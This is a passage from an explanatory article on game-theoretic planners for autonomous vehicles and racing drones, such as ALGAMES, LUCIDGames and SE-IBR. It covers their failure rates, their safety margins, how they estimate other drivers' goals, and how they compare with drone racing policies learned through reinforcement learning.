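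That fairness depends on how the designer scales the costs. If the right car's cost were twice as large, the multipliers would match when the right car was 67 centimetres from the line and the left car was 1.33 metres away. A manufacturer could therefore scale the costs to give its own cars more room without changing the solver. Still, ALGAMES shares the burden by default, whereas SE-IBR favours the ego robot.

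Sharing multipliers does not settle who goes first. Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested this by simulating 100 merges between two cars that ran ALGAMES separately from very different starting guesses. In a third of the merges, the cars began with incompatible plans. In one case, each car planned to let the other go first, and their plans became compatible after 0.2 seconds. Mismatches soon fell to 2 in 100, in some cases because the limits of the road or the cars' controls had made one of the two plans impossible.

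In the remaining cases, each car tended to stick to its own equilibrium. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest that a car should then estimate which equilibrium the other is following and switch to it. The count combines cases where both cars wait and lose time with cases where both go and could crash. Both cars had the same solver and knew each other's cost functions, so the fall to 2% is probably close to a best case.

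### Where the solver fails

The solver failed on five of the 1,000 starts in the test, typically because its first guess ignores collisions. In that guess, a faster car may drive straight through the one in front. To separate the two paths, the solver would first have to push a car well off the road, and the penalty for leaving the road keeps the solver stuck with the cars overlapping. Le Cleac'h and colleagues propose trying several random first guesses in parallel.

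No setting guarantees that ALGAMES will reach an equilibrium from an arbitrary starting guess. Newton's method converges when the guess is close to a solution, but this guarantee applies to each round of the solver and not to the whole sequence. Finding exact equilibria is intractable with many players even in much simpler games.

ALGAMES performed poorly with larger groups of cars in one simulation study. In *Multi-Vehicle Control in Roundabouts using Decentralized Game-Theoretic Planning*, Jamgochian, Menda and Kochenderfer (2022) used the published ALGAMES code to control simulated cars on paths recorded at a real roundabout. When all the cars, about six on average, were in one game, each plan took 6.43 seconds to compute and there were 4.8 collisions per 100 seconds of driving. Splitting the traffic into smaller games between cars that could see each other cut planning time to 2.24 seconds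 and collisions to 0.2 per 100 seconds.

Jamgochian and colleagues attribute some collisions to the solver failing in large games, and others to cars entering the simulation before their path was clear. They also described each path in an unusually complicated way, which increased the planning times, so the improvement is more informative than the times.

### Solvers since 2025

Newer solvers are faster, and some also check whether a plan is the best one nearby, which ALGAMES assumes without testing. Zero slope does not prove it. A car stopped directly behind an obstacle may gain nothing from a tiny move forwards or sideways, yet do better by curving around the obstacle on either side. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle because it is shaped like a mountain pass, which is level at the top but falls away on two sides.

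Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, added a test of the curvature of each car's problem and a correction that pushes the solver away from many saddles. Without the correction, their solver often stopped at points that failed the test, especially with more cars. They did not report how often ALGAMES does this, but it also stops once the slopes are zero. With the correction and up to ten random starts, their solver found a verified local equilibrium in every merge with two to seven cars and in 98% of those with eight. It was also significantly faster than ALGAMES and iLQGames at every size tested, and typically replanned a race between four miniature cars in under 130 ms.

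Zhang and Tsiotras's second solver, described in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (2026), is more than four times faster than RD3G, their 2025 solver. They describe RD3G as reportedly faster than ALGAMES. The second solver controlled six miniature race cars with an average solution time of 120 ms.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues had valued starting from the previous plan for its consistency, but Zhang and Tsiotras dropped this for those races because they found that a car could keep trying to squeeze between two rivals when it should have gone around them. Their planner instead solves the game twice in parallel from two new guesses, one with no control input and one that follows the track as if it were empty.

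## Does planning this way keep robots safe when others behave unexpectedly?

The collision-avoidance constraint keeps the ego robot's planned path away from the paths it predicts for nearby agents, but this does not guarantee the same distance from the agents themselves. If the planner keeps two drones' centres at least a distance d apart and the opponent strays from its predicted path by a distance e, the actual distance between the centres can be as small as d − e.

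In their flat-course simulations, Spica and colleagues used drones with a radius of 0.3 metres and set d to 0.8 metres, which left 20 centimetres between the two bodies. An opponent could therefore hit the ego drone only if it strayed more than 20 centimetres from its predicted path. In the three-dimensional races, SE-IBR's predictions got worse towards the end of each plan. They were also less accurate against the MPC baseline than against IBR, which plans more like SE-IBR. Replanning helps a great deal because the only error that matters is what builds up before the robot can react.

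The constraint also applies only at the planned steps. If the gap between two cars closes at 20 metres per second and the steps are a tenth of a second apart, the gap shrinks by two metres between checks.

### How a prediction goes wrong

The car on the ramp moves over because its planner predicts that the highway car will slow down. This prediction depends on an accurate model of the highway driver's goals. If the planner assumes a preferred speed of 25 metres per second and the driver wants 35, the gap may never open. The prediction also depends on the driver pursuing those goals competently. Someone looking at a phone wants to avoid a crash as much as anyone, but will not brake for a car they have not seen.

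The ALGAMES tests also showed that planning can fail because cars that know each other's goals can still follow different equilibria, and because some updates take far longer than average.

Chiu and colleagues hedge against such failures by splitting the planning period in two. The ego car assumes in the first part that the others want to harm it, and in the second that they will help avoid a collision, so the plan still relies on the others cooperating eventually.

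### Blocking depends on the opponent's caution

A racing drone that blocks its opponent depends heavily on predicting correctly how the opponent will respond. If the opponent has not seen the drone, or is willing to risk a crash, the block creates the risk of collision that the planner's constraint is meant to prevent.

Each time the ego drone replans, it again predicts that the opponent will now turn away. If the opponent keeps coming, it uses up the margin. At 0.6 metres per second, the faster drone's speed in those flat-course simulations, a drone covers 20 centimetres in a third of a second, enough time for six planning cycles. At 22 metres per second, which racing drones now reach, it covers that distance in nine milliseconds, less than a fifth of one cycle.

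*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) discusses two rules from human racing. The one-motion rule limits how often a driver may change line to defend, and the enough-space rule requires leaving room for the other car. SE-IBR has neither rule. Its minimum distance prevents planned contact, but it could weave across the track as often as the sensitivity term rewards it.

### Learning what other drivers want

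LUCIDGames uses ALGAMES as its solver, but also estimates three numbers for each nearby driver during the drive: the driver's desired speed, the desired lane and how much the driver dislikes being close to other cars. Le Cleac'h and colleagues call the third number the aggressiveness parameter, although a high value means a less aggressive driver.

1. The ego car starts with a Gaussian belief about these numbers, which consists of a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The belief is very wide at first, and it allows for drivers' goals to drift slowly.
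2. It picks a set of sample points from the belief, one at the best estimate and two more, on opposite sides, for each unknown number. Two other cars have six unknowns between them, which makes 13 points.
3. ALGAMES solves one game per point, starting from where the cars were a moment ago. Each solution predicts where the cars should be now if that guess about the drivers is right.
4. An unscented Kalman filter, a standard way to update a Gaussian belief when the model is not linear, compares these predictions with the motion the ego car observed. It shifts the belief towards the guesses that predicted well.
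5. ALGAMES plans the ego car's next move from the updated best estimate. In the cautious version, the ego car also fits ellipses around the spread of paths that the sample points predict, for example to cover 95% of it, and has to stay outside them.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose the ego car estimates another driver's desired speed at 25 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 5. Solving the games for desired speeds of 20, 25 and 30 gives predicted current speeds of 24.5, 25 and 25.5. The measured speed is 24.6, which would fit a desired speed of 21. If the measurement noise is as large as the spread of the predictions, the filter moves its estimate halfway, from 25 to 23, and the standard deviation falls to about 3.5.

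### Passing an obstacle

Le Cleac'h and colleagues demonstrate the ellipses in a scene where an obstacle blocks one lane. To get past the obstacle, a simulated human driver has to move into the ego car's lane, either in front of the ego car or behind it.

At first, the ego car knows little about the driver, and its sample points predict both outcomes. The ellipses cover both sets of paths, so the ego car slows down. After watching the other car, it infers that the driver intends to yield. The ellipses shrink, and the ego car speeds up and passes the obstacle first. The other car then changes lanes behind it. The ego car does not slow down at the start when it uses LUCIDGames without the ellipses, or when it uses a planner that predicts straight-line motion.

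This behaviour is sensible, but a demonstration in one scene doesn't establish a collision rate. The 95% refers only to uncertainty about the driver's three numbers, not to the share of real drivers who would stay inside the ellipses. Because a Gaussian has a single peak, the best estimate can also fall between two plausible intentions and match neither. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest using a mixture of Gaussians instead.

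### How quickly the estimates improve

In simulated ramp merges, LUCIDGames updated its plan and its estimates an average of 132 times a second with two cars, 38 with three and 11 with four. Le Cleac'h and colleagues round the three-car rate to 40. The three-car updates took 26 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 38 milliseconds, so some took much longer than the average, as with ALGAMES alone.

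They also ran 50 simulations of each of three scenarios and measured how far the other cars' actual paths were from those each planner predicted for the next three seconds. LUCIDGames started with an error of about four metres, but within about a second it was nearly as accurate as a planner given the drivers' true goals. The error stayed near four metres for a game-theoretic planner that never updated its initial estimate of those goals.

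LUCIDGames was only slightly more accurate than straight-line prediction when cars were overtaking on a highway, where most of them do drive straight. When cars had to avoid an obstacle, its error was roughly half as large after the first second. It also had a clear advantage in merges.

Over 12 seconds, the error in the ego car's estimate of other drivers' desired speed fell by a factor of 100 and the error for desired lane by a factor of 20, but the error for aggressiveness only halved. Aggressiveness is harder to learn because pushy and timid drivers behave the same way when cars are far apart. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since aggressiveness affects the predictions only when cars are close. But it seems to be a problem for safety, because the ego car finds out how hard a driver will push only when there is little room left.

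The main limitation of the tests is that each simulated driver computed a Nash equilibrium and replanned constantly, as LUCIDGames assumes. The match was not perfect, because Le Cleac'h and colleagues gave the drivers noisy estimates of the other cars' goals. They had good reason to use these drivers, since recorded traffic cannot react to the car running LUCIDGames. The tests show that LUCIDGames can identify the goals of drivers who play the game, but they don't show how it would respond to one who is distracted, drunk or bad at driving.

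### A check on the planner's output

Another approach is to limit what the robot can do in response to its predictions, because they may be wrong. Notomista, Wang and colleagues (2020) added such a limit to the group's car-racing planner in *Enhancing Game-Theoretic Autonomous Car Racing Using Control Barrier Functions*, to address races in which the ego car has a poor model of its opponent or a noisy measurement of the opponent's position.

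A control barrier function h assigns a safety margin to each state of the cars. The margin is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The usual condition on the controls is

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. Suppose h is the gap between two cars minus the smallest gap allowed, and κ is 1 per second. With 10 metres to spare, the ego car may close the gap at up to 10 metres per second. With one metre to spare, it may close it at one metre per second, and with nothing to spare it may not close it at all. A car that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition therefore stays there.

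This check does not require a forecast several seconds long, but the guarantee still depends on some limit on what the other car might do, because both cars affect how fast the gap changes. The ego car must also be physically able to follow the rule. In this example, a car that closes the gap as fast as the rule allows from 10 metres away has to start braking at 10 metres per second squared, about as hard as a road car can brake.

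For these reasons, a suitable function is hard to find, as Konda, Squires and colleagues point out in *Provably-Safe Autonomous Navigation of Traffic Circles*. They first choose an evasive manoeuvre, then design the function around how the car would move during it.

Notomista and colleagues wanted the ego car to overtake, or stay in front, even with incomplete information about its opponent, and report that the combination succeeded in extensive simulations. Other researchers still use barrier functions. Jardali, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control*, discuss combining them with MPC for overtaking. *Safety with Agency* presents a barrier function that a neural network learns without equations for the car's motion, and tests it with human drivers in a racing simulator.

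### Players who avoid risk

The planner can also allow for uncertainty in the game itself. Wang, Mehr and colleagues (2020), in *Game-theoretic planning for risk-aware interactive agents*, replaced each agent's average cost with the entropic risk measure, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. For an uncertain cost J, it is

R = (1/η) ln E[exp(ηJ)]

where E is the average over outcomes and η sets how cautious the agent is. When η is close to zero, R is just the average cost.

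Suppose waiting always carries a penalty of 3. Taking a gap carries a penalty of 1 if the other car yields, which happens 90% of the time, and 11 if it doesn't. The average penalty for taking the gap is only 2, so a driver who minimizes the average goes. A risk-sensitive driver with η = 0.5 waits, because the rare bad outcome raises the gap's score to about 6.5.

Wang and colleagues' method approximates a feedback equilibrium, whereas ALGAMES computes an open-loop one. Stanford reports that in merging and roundabout tests, Wang and colleagues' method made faster and safer decisions than models that ignored either risk or the interaction between drivers. In *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (2022), Chandra, Wang and colleagues later estimated each driver's attitude to risk from their driving style and used the estimate in a similar planner.

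The measure covers only outcomes that the model includes, so driver behaviour outside the assumed uncertainty does not affect the score, however cautious η makes the planner.

### Players who make mistakes

In a Nash equilibrium, everyone chooses their best response to the others. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021) relaxes this by assuming that people usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−Q/T), where Q is the action's expected cost given how the others behave, and T is a "temperature" that sets how random the person's choices are.

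If a driver's penalty is 1 for braking and 3 for carrying on, the driver brakes 88% of the time when T is 1 and 98% of the time when T is 0.5. As T approaches zero, the mistakes disappear and the result is the Nash equilibrium again. As T grows very large, the driver acts at random. Mehr and colleagues set T to 1 for everyone.

They used the model to learn drivers' costs from 87 real merges at one highway ramp in China. It predicted the cars' positions significantly better than a method that learned each driver's costs separately, and about as well as a standard car-following model fitted to the same data. They appear to have tested the predictions on the same merges they had learned from, which makes good results easier to get.

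The model was less accurate than the two other methods at reproducing the gap that matters most for safety, between the merging car and the car behind it. This gap averaged 7.4 metres in the recordings and 8.7 in the model's simulations, while the other methods came within about 0.6 metres of the recorded average. The model also only predicted how these drivers would behave, and no planner had to merge among them.

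A game-theoretic planner can also account for human behaviour more directly. *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games* (2024) describes a case where a vehicle's goal is close to a person, and neither the game-theoretic plan nor a plan learned by imitation is safe for both the vehicle and the person. The proposed planner, KLGame, rewards each agent for reaching its goal and for staying close to a reference behaviour learned from data.

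### Learning safety by racing

Davide Scaramuzza, a co-author of the 2018 drone-racing planner, has since taken a different approach. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to fly a drone among several rivals without computing an equilibrium or enforcing a distance limit during the race. They argue that robots will learn to share space safely by having to deal with one another, rather than through isolated safety constraints.

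In training, one learning drone raced simulated opponents. These were earlier versions of itself three-quarters of the time, and otherwise came from a fixed league of 20 other policies, including four that flew as fast as possible and could not see other drones. The simulator also modelled the downward rush of air from each drone's propellers, which can disturb a drone below. Training took about 27 hours on one graphics card.

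The network then flew real drones at up to 22 metres per second against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, it completed every lap, while Schaepper completed 53% of the course on average before crashing. In four races with three autonomous drones, the drones averaged 92% of the course and Schaepper 58%. He finished ahead of an autonomous drone only once, after two of them had collided with each other. He never crashed when flying alone, and he said that falling behind early pushes human pilots into riskier lines.

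Schaepper's drone and an autonomous drone made contact once in mid-air. That is encouraging for a network that had never trained with a human, but nine races are too few to estimate how often it would hit a human-piloted drone. The autonomous drones also received every drone's position and velocity from a motion-capture system, while Schaepper flew by onboard video.

In the simulations, which are larger, the network crashed in 23% of cases, averaged over races with one to eight drones, while policies trained alone crashed in 78%. But the policies trained alone could not see their opponents, so almost any awareness of other drones would improve on them. When four copies of one such policy raced together, they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate.

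In a more informative comparison, where drones could see each other, four that trained together learned to avoid one another almost perfectly. But when one of them raced copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the course, because it had learned its partners' habits. Drones that trained against their own earlier versions completed about 90% in four-drone races, and so did those that also faced the league. The league made more difference in larger fields, although completion still fell to 56% with eight drones. These results support the argument for varied opponents and suggest a weakness in tests like those of ALGAMES and LUCIDGames, where every car plans in much the same way.

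Geles and colleagues penalised the drones for crashing and for coming within 20 centimetres of each other, so the results do not show that competition alone makes drones safe. A stronger penalty made them safer but slower, and the designers had to decide how much speed to give up for safety. They set this trade-off in the training reward, whereas Schwager's planners have a limit that applies at every planned step.

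Supporters of planning can reply that an engineer can inspect the minimum distance, the goals assigned to each driver and the path predicted for each car. After a crash, investigators can check whether the solver failed, the prediction was wrong or the minimum distance was too small. A trained network has no explicit distances, goals or predicted paths to inspect, and Geles and colleagues acknowledge that this makes accountability harder. As a partial remedy, they map how the network's estimate of future reward changes as a drone moves. The estimates are low near opponents and along the paths ahead of them, but the maps cover only the situations that someone chooses to examine.

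A planner whose crashes can be explained is not necessarily safer, and no one has yet raced the Zurich drones against SE-IBR or any other game-theoretic planner. The baselines in the Zurich study were all learned policies. Some researchers now combine learning with game theory. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a driving policy with a game model that predicts what nearby vehicles will do and how risky it is. It also adds a barrier that adjusts the safety boundary according to how uncertain those predictions are.
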